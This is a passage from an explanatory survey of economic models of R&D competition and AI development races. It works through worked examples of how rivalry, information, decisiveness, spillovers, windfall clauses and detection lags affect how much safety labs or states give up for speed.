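When progress is gradual, haste can therefore decide a race between close rivals but is useless between distant ones. Larger steps weaken both effects. But the example leaves out how firms react to each other. In Harris and Vickers's models, followers ease off, so a lead would count for even more than it does in the table. The example also assumes that a shortcut speeds up the whole remaining course. A lab that saves two weeks once by skipping a round of tests gains much less than one that works 10 percent faster for years. In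 a sudden race, a shortcut may be worth more than a 10 percent speedup if, for example, it lets a lab run a decisive experiment that a careful lab would rule out.

### Gambling from behind

A follower can also improve its chance of winning without working faster. Suppose that in the 100-step race, the firm 30 percent behind switches to a riskier line of research. Its progress now comes in jumps of ten steps, but each jump takes ten times as long on average as a single step, so its average speed stays the same. Its chance of winning rises from 1 to 18 percent. Cutting corners to go 10 percent faster would have raised it only to 5 percent. If the leader made the same switch while its rival kept taking single steps, the leader's chance would fall from 99 to 86 percent.

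Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which the leader chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. Cabral and Anderson, in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe*, reach a similar result in a model of continuous competition without a finish line, where the choice of technology affects only how much the gap between the players fluctuates. Patient players play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* likewise finds that followers are more likely to choose the riskier of two paths that require the same effort on average.

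Close rivals may also gamble. *Go for Broke or Play it Safe* gives a condition under which both players take risks whenever neither is too far ahead. The gap between them then fluctuates so much that one soon becomes dominant. This limits the expected length of a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is strong.

Followers may also gamble by taking a different approach from the leader's. If a follower uses the same approach, the two tend to succeed and fail together, and the follower stays behind. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, shows that a follower therefore has a reason to choose a different approach even when it is less promising. On average, the leader then pulls further ahead.

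Firms therefore choose, to some extent, how sudden their progress is. When a field advances in small steps, a distant follower has a reason to look for a big one. Risky research doesn't have to lead to an unsafe product, since a lab can test an unusual system as carefully as an ordinary one. But the lab may have less experience of how a new approach fails, so a follower could add to the danger even if it gains little by skipping tests.

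### When knowledge leaks

In all these models, each firm keeps what it learns to itself, so there are no spillovers. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models two firms whose research lowers their own production costs and, through leaks, their rival's. The firms first choose how much research to do and then compete for customers, with no finish line or single winner.

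Suppose a firm must spend 2x² on research to cut its own unit cost by x, the most any customer would pay is 100 above the initial unit cost, and the price falls by 1 with each additional unit sold.

| Share of each saving that leaks | Competing firms: cost cut from own research | Firms that coordinate research: cost cut from own research |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 5.9 |
| Half | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| All | 6.3 | 14.3 |

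Competing firms do less research as leaks grow, because part of what each firm spends helps its rival. Firms that coordinate do more research as leaks grow. They agree to hold back when nothing leaks, because one firm's research then only hurts the other, and they agree to do more when a lot leaks, because each firm's research then helps both. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin restated this contrast in an erratum to their article, after misprints had obscured the case with small leaks.

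Competing firms can make faster progress while doing less research if each benefits from its rival's results. In the example, each firm's costs fall by 12.5 with no leakage and by 14.3 with half leakage, including the savings from its rival's research. The same reasoning could apply to safety research. If its results spread easily, competing labs will do too little of it, and an agreement to share the work could lead them to do more.

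Leaks also change how close competitors are to each other. Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2000), in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, modelled an industry where a laggard has to catch up with the leader's technology before it can compete for the lead. Neck-and-neck firms have the most to gain from innovating, because moving ahead lets them escape fierce competition. In the published version, Aghion and colleagues found that a little imitation almost always speeds up growth because it creates more of these close contests, but too much slows growth down.

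In a simplified calculation, two firms compete forever, and neither can get more than one step ahead. The leader earns 10 a year, while a follower earns nothing and level firms compete their profits away. A firm that wants a rate of discovery h pays 100h² a year, and the discount rate is again 0.1. A follower can catch up through its own research or by copying the leader. Copying is free and happens at the rate in the first column. A rate of 0.2 means copying alone would take five years on average.

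| Rate of copying per year | Each level firm's h | Share of time the firms are level | New steps at the frontier per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.232 | 14% | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.136 | 45% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.045 | 92% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.024 | 98% | 0.5 |

Copying always weakens effort when the firms are level, because whichever one moves ahead will keep its lead for less time. But without copying, the firms are level only 14 percent of the time. The rest of the time, one firm leads and the other is too discouraged to catch up quickly. Some copying shortens these periods enough to double the rate of progress. When copying takes six months on average, the firms are almost always level, but moving ahead is worth so little that neither tries very hard.

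The effect on corner-cutting should follow a similar pattern. Extra leakage gives rivals a reason to hurry when leaders are far ahead and little leaks, because it brings rivals close enough to compete. When rivals are already close, it mainly reduces what they can win by hurrying. The prize structure also affects the incentive to hurry. If level firms each earned 4 a year instead of nothing, and there were no copying, each would choose a rate of 0.165 instead of 0.232, because it would gain less by pulling ahead.

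Firms sometimes share knowledge on purpose. In the two-step race that Grossman and Shapiro studied, a leader can license its first discovery to the follower for a fee. With the figures used above, the firms' combined expected profit is 30 without a license and 40 with one, so both can gain. The license also puts the firms level with one step to go. Each then works at a rate of 0.1, whereas without the license the leader works at 0.089 and the follower at 0.024. Grossman and Shapiro found that a joint venture for the first step can even lower the firms' combined profits, because it guarantees an intense contest over the second. An agreement between AI labs to pool their early research could therefore lead to a faster and closer finish unless it also covered the final stage.

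## AI race models with a single choice between speed and safety

Most patent-race models leave out the possibility that the invention itself does harm. AI race models include it, and the simplest ones reduce the race to a single decision about how much safety to give up for speed. Gan splits a lab's incentive to race into impatience, disregard for the harm a disaster would do to others, and the contest for first place. In a model where nothing takes time, impatience has no effect, so the effect of the contest is easier to see.

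### How close rivals give up safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) sets out the model that much of the later work extends. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, which is how fast it could build one without precautions, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, x − s, finishes first. Its system then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions don't affect these probabilities, because those teams never finish.

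A team that wins safely gets 1, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. For a company, enmity measures how much worse second place is than first, even if the rivals aren't hostile to each other. In a winner-take-all race, e = 1 because losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.3 and 1.1, each knows the other's capability, and e is 0.5. If both were completely safe, the leader would win and get a payoff of 1, while the follower would get 0.5. But the follower could lower its safety to just under 0.8, win, and get an expected payoff of almost 0.8. The leader would have to give up some safety to stay in front, the follower would respond, and so on.

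This stops when the follower would rather lose than take the risk needed to win. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the follower must go just below s − 0.2, because it has to make up the gap in capability. Winning is then worth about s − 0.2 to the follower, and losing is worth 0.5 × s. The two are equal at s = 0.4, so the leader settles there, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. More generally, if the gap is Δ, the leader's safety is

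s = Δ / e,

or 1 if the gap is at least as large as e. Halving the gap to 0.1 would halve the leader's safety to 0.2, and two level teams would take no precautions at all.

The leader in this example would also have won if both teams had been careful. It gives up safety only to discourage the follower from overtaking, and both teams end up worse off, with 0.4 and 0.2 instead of 1 and 0.5. A slight lead is dangerous here because the follower can close it at once by dropping precautions, whereas in the patent races with small, predictable steps, a slight lead was enough to make the follower quit.

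### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues compare whole races by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in capability usually outweigh anything a team can gain by choosing speed over safety. The table applies their formulas to μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everything |
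|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

With μ = 2, the risk is higher with five teams than with two at either level of enmity, whatever the teams know. This is partly because extra teams narrow the average gap between the best two, from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. But extra teams can also lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the risks and strong ones are careful, so a disaster requires a weak winner, which becomes less likely as more teams join. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

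In this model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Learning about rivals' capabilities usually raises the risk because closely matched teams find out that they are close, but it can also lower it. For example, if μ and e are both 0.5, two teams that know only their own capabilities face a 78 percent risk, which falls to 67 percent when they learn each other's.

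Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss whether progress is gradual or sudden. The closest parameter in their model is μ, since a technology that advances in large, uneven steps would tend to leave teams further apart than cutting safety could make up for. On this reading, large steps reduce the risk. With two teams, e = 0.5 and known capabilities, the risk falls from 67 percent at μ = 0.5 to 23 percent at μ = 2 and 12 percent at μ = 4. However, the model fixes every team's capability before the race begins, so a later jump can never overturn a lead. Armstrong and colleagues' own practical lesson from μ is to favor technical approaches that offer little reward for taking risks.

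### When luck plays a part

The team with the higher score always wins in that model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, make victory a matter of chance. They study two states that compete for a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI system. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state i beats state j with chance

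1 / (1 + exp(−m(k_i − k_j))).

The number m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, each competitor is equally likely to win. A competitor with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 69 percent of the time at m = 4 and 98 percent of the time at m = 20. In the limit of infinite m, the better performer always wins, as in Armstrong's model.

The next table solves the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues for states that know each other's capabilities, with e = 0.5.

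| Decisiveness (m) | Disaster risk with level rivals | With a capability gap of 0.2 | With a capability gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 3% | 4% |
| 8 | 50% | 43% | 11% |
| 20 | 80% | 64% | 17% |
| No limit | 100% | 60% | 0% |

Luck makes evenly matched rivals much more careful. At m = 4, giving up safety improves a state's chance of winning too little to justify the added risk. Luck has the opposite effect in the last column, where the follower is 0.5 behind. If the better performer always wins, the follower has no chance and the leader can ignore it. With some luck involved, the follower could win, so it cuts back on safety and the leader gives up some safety too.

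Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk always rises with decisiveness when states don't know each other's capabilities, unless the risk is zero. When capabilities are public, they prove only that risk is greater at unlimited decisiveness than at very low decisiveness. In their simulations of that case, risk rises sharply with decisiveness, then declines slightly above about m = 20.

Lower decisiveness can also reverse the finding that public information is dangerous. In one example, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, states that know each other's capabilities run a greater risk than states that know only their own when m is above 6, but a smaller risk when it is below 6. Public information is dangerous mainly when it reveals a close race. As luck matters more, close rivals quickly become more careful, because a small sacrifice of safety no longer decides the winner. States that know only their own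 capabilities respond more slowly. Weak states still gamble because they can't tell whether their rival is too far ahead to catch.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of decisiveness with the early history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results. By 1942, the United States could forecast the remaining work fairly well. It spent heavily to finish first and went ahead with the Trinity test in 1945 despite worries that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States had also entered the war by 1942, which made losing the race worse, so the example can't separate the effect of decisiveness from that of enmity.

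### How a jump changes both the odds and the stakes

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology refines an existing one, and low decisiveness when researchers must search widely for an idea that works. Decisiveness is the closest match in their model to the difference between gradual and sudden progress, though they don't describe it that way. Many small, predictable steps resemble high decisiveness because small advantages add up, as they did in the example that varied the number of steps. One unpredictable breakthrough resembles low decisiveness.

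A jump also affects enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that losing matters more when the new technology brings a large increase in capability. For example, states would be unlikely to abandon safety to be first with a slightly better fighter jet. Sudden progress may therefore lower m and raise e, which have opposing effects.

For exactly level states that know each other's capabilities, solving the model gives

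s = 2 / (m × e),

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose progress in small steps has m = 16 and e = 0.25, because the better performer usually wins but winning isn't worth much more than coming second. Each state then chooses s = 0.5. An unpredictable jump with m = 4 and e = 1 gives the same level of safety. The worst case is a large jump that both states can foresee, such as one that requires only a known amount of computing power. With m = 16 and e = 1, safety falls to about 0.13. What matters for level rivals is therefore how far a jump raises the stakes compared with how much it adds to the role of luck.

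Gradual progress may add another danger if both states run risky tests along the way. In an extension of the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster, so each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution. If both states' precautions count equally, e is 0.9 and neither state knows its own capability, states that were already cutting corners choose 45 percent less safety than they do when only the winner's precautions matter.

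### When the laggard catches up

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe show that a race can become less dangerous when a laggard catches up, if states learn to use a technology more safely as they advance. The formula s = Δ / e suggests that catching up always makes the race more dangerous. A laggard that is very hostile to the leader and not too far behind may deploy a technology before it understands the risks. If it catches up, it has less reason to take that chance, so the shared risk falls. A laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable holds back until it has caught up, so closing the gap makes the race more dangerous.

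A simple example shows why enmity and capability both matter. Suppose a laggard counts a disaster as a harm of 100 and losing the race as a harm of D, which grows with enmity. It will lose if it waits, but if it deploys now, it has a 40 percent chance of winning, a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 40 percent chance of losing anyway. The expected harm from deploying now is 20 + 0.4 × D, so the laggard does so if D is above about 33. A weaker laggard with the same risk of disaster but only a 10 percent chance of winning deploys now if D is above about 67. Now suppose either laggard could deploy with a 5 percent risk of disaster after catching up. If it would otherwise have deployed early, catching up lowers the risk it creates from 20 to 5 percent, but if it would otherwise have held back, catching up raises that risk from zero to 5 percent.

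Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also find that safer technology can lead to riskier behavior. If a state has been holding back its most dangerous technology, a partial improvement in safety may lead it to go ahead, which cancels some or all of the benefit. Nothing in these results corresponds directly to the size of a step in capability. They could still be applied to sudden progress, though the paper doesn't propose this, by asking whether a jump increases understanding as well as capability. If it increases only capability, the laggard would gain the means to win without the knowledge that would make it careful.

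Outsiders can also change the gap on purpose. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A government or cloud provider can lower the price for some of them. The effect depends on θ, which measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. If performance and safety research both grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them, doubling both budgets multiplies a developer's odds of avoiding disaster by 1.41 when θ = 0, leaves them unchanged when θ = 1, and multiplies them by 0.71 when θ = 2.

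When θ is high, a discount for the less productive developer brings it close enough to compete, and both developers cut corners on safety. The same discount for the more productive developer is less harmful and may help, because it reduces the competitive pressure on the likely winner. At the highest values of θ in one example, giving no discount is best. When θ is low and every developer can cause a disaster, helping the less productive developer is better. Developers are then willing to invest in safety even in a close race, while a wider gap would push the less productive one to cut corners.

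Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough discount for a single developer can make a disaster as unlikely as desired, even where a small discount would make one more likely. The favored developer becomes so hard to catch that it can spend freely on safety. This result depends on a fixed reward for winning, because a developer that profits from better performance even without rivals would still have a reason to hurry. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims numerically for many combinations of parameters but did not prove them for all cases.

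Progress is gradual in their model because performance rises smoothly with computing power. The parameter closest to decisiveness is β, the exponent on a developer's spending on performance, although they don't describe it that way. A developer that spends twice as much on performance as an otherwise equal rival wins 59 percent of the time if β is 0.5 and 80 percent if β is 2.

### Many firms with limited resources

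A discount lets a developer spend more on both speed and safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that must divide a fixed supply of resources between the two. In this model, splitting the same total among more firms increases the share that goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though building AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that succeeds. Dziuda's explanation, reported by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), is that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose AGI has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster whoever builds it. If there is no disaster, the winner gains 100 and the other firms gain nothing. A disaster costs every firm 150. Building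 AGI is then worth −25 on average to the firm that succeeds, so a firm with no rivals would not build it. But a rival's success is worth −75 on average to the firm, so if its rivals won't stop, it prefers to build AGI first.

The firm loses an average of 75 to disaster in both cases, so the size of the loss cancels out when the two are compared. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the same cancellation in firms' decisions about when to deploy AGI, and concludes that even a much worse catastrophe wouldn't deter them. In the example, this is true only because every firm's system is equally dangerous and somebody is certain to build one. If the firm's own system had a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster, the firm would still race when the loss from a disaster is 150. It would not race if the loss were 1,500, because its own success would be worth −860 and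 a rival's −750.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm has more to put into precautions. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe when few firms are competing. The researchers also find that a firm can benefit from credibly promising to slow down, because its rivals then slow down too.

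Adding rivals increases the danger in some models but not in others. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that two competitors are the worst case and that additional ones make everyone more careful. Each player chooses how powerful and unrestricted to make its technology, and the most reckless choice determines the risk for all. A player that is more careful than its rivals gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so every player matches the most reckless one. With more players, a slight increase in power is less likely to decide who wins, so the temptation to go further is weaker. Polborn's equilibrium condition implies that two players are the worst case only if the prize for winning is no larger than the loss from a disaster. If the prize is larger, the temptation is stronger with three players than with two.

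The two models reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about how a new competitor affects existing firms. In the comparison by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a new competitor takes resources from existing firms, leaving each with less to spend on safety. In Polborn's model, the only drawback of caution is a lower chance of winning, and a new competitor only reduces the other firms' chances. The first assumption seems more realistic when rivals compete for the same limited supply of chips.

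Polborn's model also has a measure of decisiveness, α, which sets how strongly a player's relative power affects its chance of winning. If α is high enough, every player drops all restrictions, even if it fears a disaster far more than it values victory. As with m, many small steps correspond most closely to a high α, though Polborn doesn't make this connection. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe a race to a single event, the arrival of AGI, so their model is closer to sudden progress. Their main results concern the number of firms and their resources rather than the size of the steps.

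### Sharing the winner's profits

Competitors can also make losing less bad by agreeing in advance to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such an agreement to Armstrong's model. Under a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI developers promise to give a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. Developers then have less to gain from winning, and the losers get some value from the donations.

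The effect depends on how much firms care about those causes. Bova and colleagues measure this on the same scale as enmity, where 0 means that a firm values a donation as much as keeping the money and 1 means that it considers a donation as bad as a disaster. The table uses the first example again, with a gap of 0.2, e = 0.5, and donations at 0.4 on this scale.

| Share of the prize given away | Leader's safety | Leader expects | Follower expects |
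|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 71% | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If the winner gives away half the prize, a safe win is worth 0.8 to the winner and 0.55 to the loser. The loser gets about 69 percent as much as the winner, up from 50 percent, so effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.31. The follower is less willing to take risks to overtake, and the leader can be safer without losing its place. The leader does best by giving away about 71 percent, the smallest share that removes the risk completely, because being much more likely to get a prize outweighs keeping less of it.

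Firms can also benefit from signing the windfall clause before they know who will lead. With two firms, μ = 2 and e = 0.5, Bova and colleagues find that both gain from promising the entire windfall if donations score no worse than about 0.4. Firms have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous, because they gain more from making it safe. But a leader far enough ahead to be completely safe would only lose money by signing. The clause also depends on every competitor signing and the winner keeping its promise, and a company with such an advantage might be able to obstruct the courts.

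The promise in a windfall clause covers only extremely large profits, which a sudden breakthrough could bring to one company. If progress is gradual and several companies earn ordinary profits from each improvement, the clause might never take effect, and close rivals would still have a reason to cut corners on safety at every step.

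## AI race models in which danger builds up over time

In some AI race models, danger grows while companies earn money, watch each other, and choose whether to slow down or stop. Models with a single choice between speed and safety can't show this behavior during a race. Most models with growing danger assume a shared hazard, which is a risk of disaster that one competitor's progress creates and every competitor bears.

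### Short and long races

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two developers that need W rounds of work to win a prize B. In each round, a developer can work safely, which costs c, or unsafely, which costs nothing and is s times as fast. The two also split an income b every round, and the faster one gets more. If a developer is caught working unsafely, it earns nothing that round. Unsafe work may cause a setback that destroys all the developer's winnings. In the basic version, the setback doesn't harm the rival.

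The table applies these payoffs to one of the paper's examples, with B = 10,000, b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. The chance of detection is 10 percent per round, and a developer that always works unsafely has a 60 percent chance of a setback. Each figure is a developer's average payoff per round.

| Rounds in the race | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
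|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51 | 61 | 0.8 | 31 |
| 10,000 | 1.50 | 1.46 | 0.84 | 1.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.01 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The shortest race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers work unsafely and earn 31, although they would earn 51 if both worked safely. With 10,000 rounds, each does best by matching its rival. With a million rounds, working safely always earns more, because the prize adds only 0.01 per round and a setback would cost far more in ordinary income.

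Han and colleagues then let a population of developers copy whichever strategy earns the most. In short races, developers are collectively better off working safely if the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/s, but copying leads them to work safely only if that chance is above 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between the two thresholds, unsafe work spreads even though it leaves everyone poorer. Adding a third strategy, which starts safely and then copies the rival's last move, doesn't change the thresholds.

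In this model, developers' best choices depend on the size of the final prize compared with the income available before it. Splitting the same race into ten times as many rounds, each with a tenth of the income and cost, wouldn't change their total payoffs or best choices, so a long race isn't the same as gradual progress. Gradual progress makes safety more attractive here only if it lets companies earn more along the way. The model also leaves out luck, so an unsafe developer always finishes ahead of a safe one.

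If a setback also hurts the rival, the thresholds for short races stay the same, but developers in long races become more willing to take risks. Han and colleagues recommend encouraging unsafe work in some long races where the risk is low. Their measure of welfare counts only the developers' payoffs, so the recommendation doesn't account for harm to the public.

Developers also act on how long they expect the race to last, and they may be wrong. The version of *To Regulate or Not* published in 2020 warns that belief in a race can have real consequences whether or not the race exists.

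### When firms can stop for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop permanently. Both earn profits throughout. The danger comes only from advancing the frontier, meaning the more capable of the two technologies, as if a disaster will happen when the frontier crosses some unknown line. Once both firms have stopped, the danger ends and they keep their profits.

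A firm decides whether to continue by comparing the rate at which further progress would raise its profits with the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes. If progress would raise profits by 30 percent a year and the hazard is 20 percent a year, the firm continues, because continuing a little longer increases the value of all its future profits faster than it puts them at risk. If the hazard rises with capability, the firm stops when the hazard reaches 30 percent a year.

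The gain from progress also depends on the rival. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the frontier can't stop advancing before the point where a monopolist would stop, because a rival's progress gives a firm at least as much reason to advance as it would have alone. They also prove that the frontier can't advance past the point where the proportional profit gain for a firm level with its rival equals the hazard. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop and will stop too, because no further gain is worth the risk.

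The next table applies both limits to one of their examples, treating its unit of time as a year. In this example, a firm's profit grows 30 percent a year if its market share stays constant, and the hazard rises by a factor of about 1.5 each year. The first column measures decisiveness by the market share of a firm one year ahead.

| Share for a firm one year ahead | Hazard at the start, per year | Firms stop advancing after | Chance of disaster by then |
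|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 1.0 years | 22% |
| 73% | 20% | 1.9 to 3.5 years | 44% to 78% |
| 88% | 20% | 1.6 to 4.7 years | 36% to 94% |
| 73% | 40% | 0.9 to 1.7 years | 36% to 63% |

Competition can push the frontier much further when customers strongly favor the better product. Doubling the hazard makes firms stop sooner, but they still accept a large chance of disaster because they count only their own lost profits and can't lose more than they own.

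This restraint depends on each firm seeing its rival stop. In their example of slow detection, Fudenberg and Koh assume a very high hazard, equivalent to a 63 percent chance of disaster each year. For every dollar a firm currently earns per year, stopping together is worth $10 and racing forever is worth $1.18. Stopping alone is worth $0.74 if the rival never notices, but $4.68 if the rival notices after a year on average and then stops.

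If a firm takes more than 15 years on average to detect that its rival has stopped, neither firm gains by stopping first against a rival that will race until it sees a stop. Racing until disaster is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing only its own plan, although there are also equilibria in which both stop. With faster detection, every equilibrium ends in a stop. Each firm would still prefer the other to stop first, so both may go too far, but the expected overshoot shrinks toward zero as detection gets faster. The detection limit rises with the hazard. If the hazard were 60 percent a year instead of 100, the limit would be seven years instead of 15.

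Distrust can do more damage than slow detection. In the same example, suppose detection takes two years on average and each firm fears that its rival is irrational and will never stop. If each firm thinks its rival has less than about a 9 percent chance of being rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Between 9 and 17 percent, firms may either stop at once or race forever. Above 17 percent, two rational firms are increasingly unlikely to race forever, and at 50 percent the chance that they do is at most about 4 percent.

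Faster detection can also backfire, because a firm then loses less by racing until it has confirmed that its rival stopped. If each firm gives its rival an 8 percent chance of being rational, both may stop immediately when detection takes longer than about 2.3 years. When it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they always race. When it takes less than seven months, they can again stop, because the first to stop no longer has to wait long for the other.

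The restraining effect of hazard can reverse if the danger continues after firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm then stops only when its proportional profit gain falls to

(yearly rise in the hazard) / (discount rate + current hazard).

Suppose the discount rate is 10 percent and further progress would raise the firm's profits by 30 percent and the annual hazard by 10 percentage points. If the current hazard is 10 percent, the threshold for the profit increase is 50 percent, so the firm stops. If the current hazard is 40 percent, the threshold is only 20 percent, so the firm continues, because it is already likely to lose everything and has less to protect.

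### Keeping pace with safety

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can slow down, pause and restart, so they can limit the danger without stopping permanently. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction of the firms' top speed. The firms are safe as long as the frontier stays within what safety knowledge can handle. If the frontier moves beyond that, both firms are in danger until safety knowledge catches up, even if they pause. Racing means advancing at full speed, while pacing means advancing no faster than safety knowledge.

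Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits by 50 percent and lowers its rival's by 25 percent, and that safety advances at 60 percent of full speed. Profits grow at 25 percent a year if both firms race, and at 15 percent, with no danger, if both pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety. If the hazard beyond the safety limit is below 10 percent a year, both firms do better by racing, so they can't sustain pacing.

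The threshold is higher for a firm whose rival will race whatever happens. If the firm slows to the speed of safety, its rival gains on it, and it gives up 20 percentage points of profit growth. But if the firm is the leader, slowing down lets it avoid the hazard for as long as the frontier stays within the safety limit. When the hazard is above 20 percent, slowing down is worthwhile even against such a rival, so racing forever is no longer an equilibrium of this kind.

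When the hazard is between 10 and 20 percent, the firms may either race or pace. At 15 percent, assuming a discount rate of 30 percent, pacing is worth a third more to each firm than racing, but neither can bring it about alone if the other is committed to racing. Faster safety progress lowers both thresholds. If safety advanced at 80 percent of full speed, they would fall to 5 and 10 percent, and pacing would be the only outcome at a hazard of 15 percent.

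Even firms that would otherwise pace themselves may give up on doing so if capability gets too far ahead of safety. At a hazard of 15 percent, two equally capable firms in this example would pause only if safety could catch up within about a year. If it would take longer, they would prefer to race, because pausing would mean losing growth while the danger continued. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can't jump ahead because their speed is limited, but the calculation suggests that a sudden jump could carry the frontier so far beyond the safety limit that firms would no longer find it worthwhile to wait.

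Pacing also becomes harder if rivals see a capability only when a firm deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly speeds up during a six-month lag gains 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 months of full-speed progress on a rival that keeps pacing. The firm's development is smooth throughout, but it looks like a jump to the rival, which believed there was no lead until the first deployment exposed the deception.

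The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to the example.

| Hazard beyond the safety limit, per year | Possible outcomes if rivals see progress at once | Longest lag at which firms can sustain pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Racing | None |
| 11% | Racing or pacing | 8 months |
| 15% | Racing or pacing | 4 years |
| 25% | Pacing | Any lag |

At a hazard of 11 percent, firms benefit only slightly from pacing, so even a modest hidden lead makes cheating worthwhile. At 15 percent, the threat of an open race deters cheating for much longer. At 25 percent, racing is too dangerous to be worth any hidden lead. Racing together is also an equilibrium at every lag, but here Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker test that doesn't require firms' threats to be credible. They suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the testing organization METR, track their internal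 research.

### How much of the hurry comes from competition

Gan models how much competition between labs speeds up AI development during the takeoff, the period from automated machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. The pace of capability growth equals research productivity times the square root of the compute a lab devotes to research, so four times as much compute doubles the pace. Better models make research more productive, so the same compute achieves ten times as much at the end of the takeoff as at the start. Each lab's total compute also doubles every six months.

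Safety knowledge grows as labs do safety research, even if they pause capability work. A year of research at the normal rate reduces the danger at every later stage to 36 percent of what it would have been. Each month that a powerful model is in use adds risk, and so does each gain in capability, because training a stronger model produces one with unknown properties. Slowing down gives safety knowledge more time to grow, but labs also spend more months with each dangerous model.

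Gan takes the model's main inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from measurements. In the scenario, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan set the value of arriving early so that three competing labs would choose this speed and put half of their compute into capability research. The 18 months is therefore an assumption, and the model calculates how the labs would behave under other conditions.

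| Condition | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the danger its own research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Arriving early doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule sets the pace that is best for the three labs together. Competing labs go faster because they want to win the commercial prize and because each ignores the losses a disaster would impose on the other two. For a racing lab, a month's delay reduces its expected value by 0.25 percent because it values later rewards less, and by 2.5 percent because its chance at the prize falls. Since it counts only a third of the danger it creates, it accepts the delay only if the full reduction in hazard is at least three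 times this combined loss, or about 8.3 percentage points. Under the common rule, a reduction of only 0.25 points is enough to justify a month's delay.

The share of the risk attributed to the contest for the prize depends on which cause is removed first. The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first achieves 63 of those points, or 91 percent. If each lab first counts all the danger its research adds, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The two shares average 65 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's share is 69 percent when it is removed first, 20 percent when it is removed second, and 44 percent on average. The contest is therefore the larger cause, on average, only in the more dangerous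 scenario.

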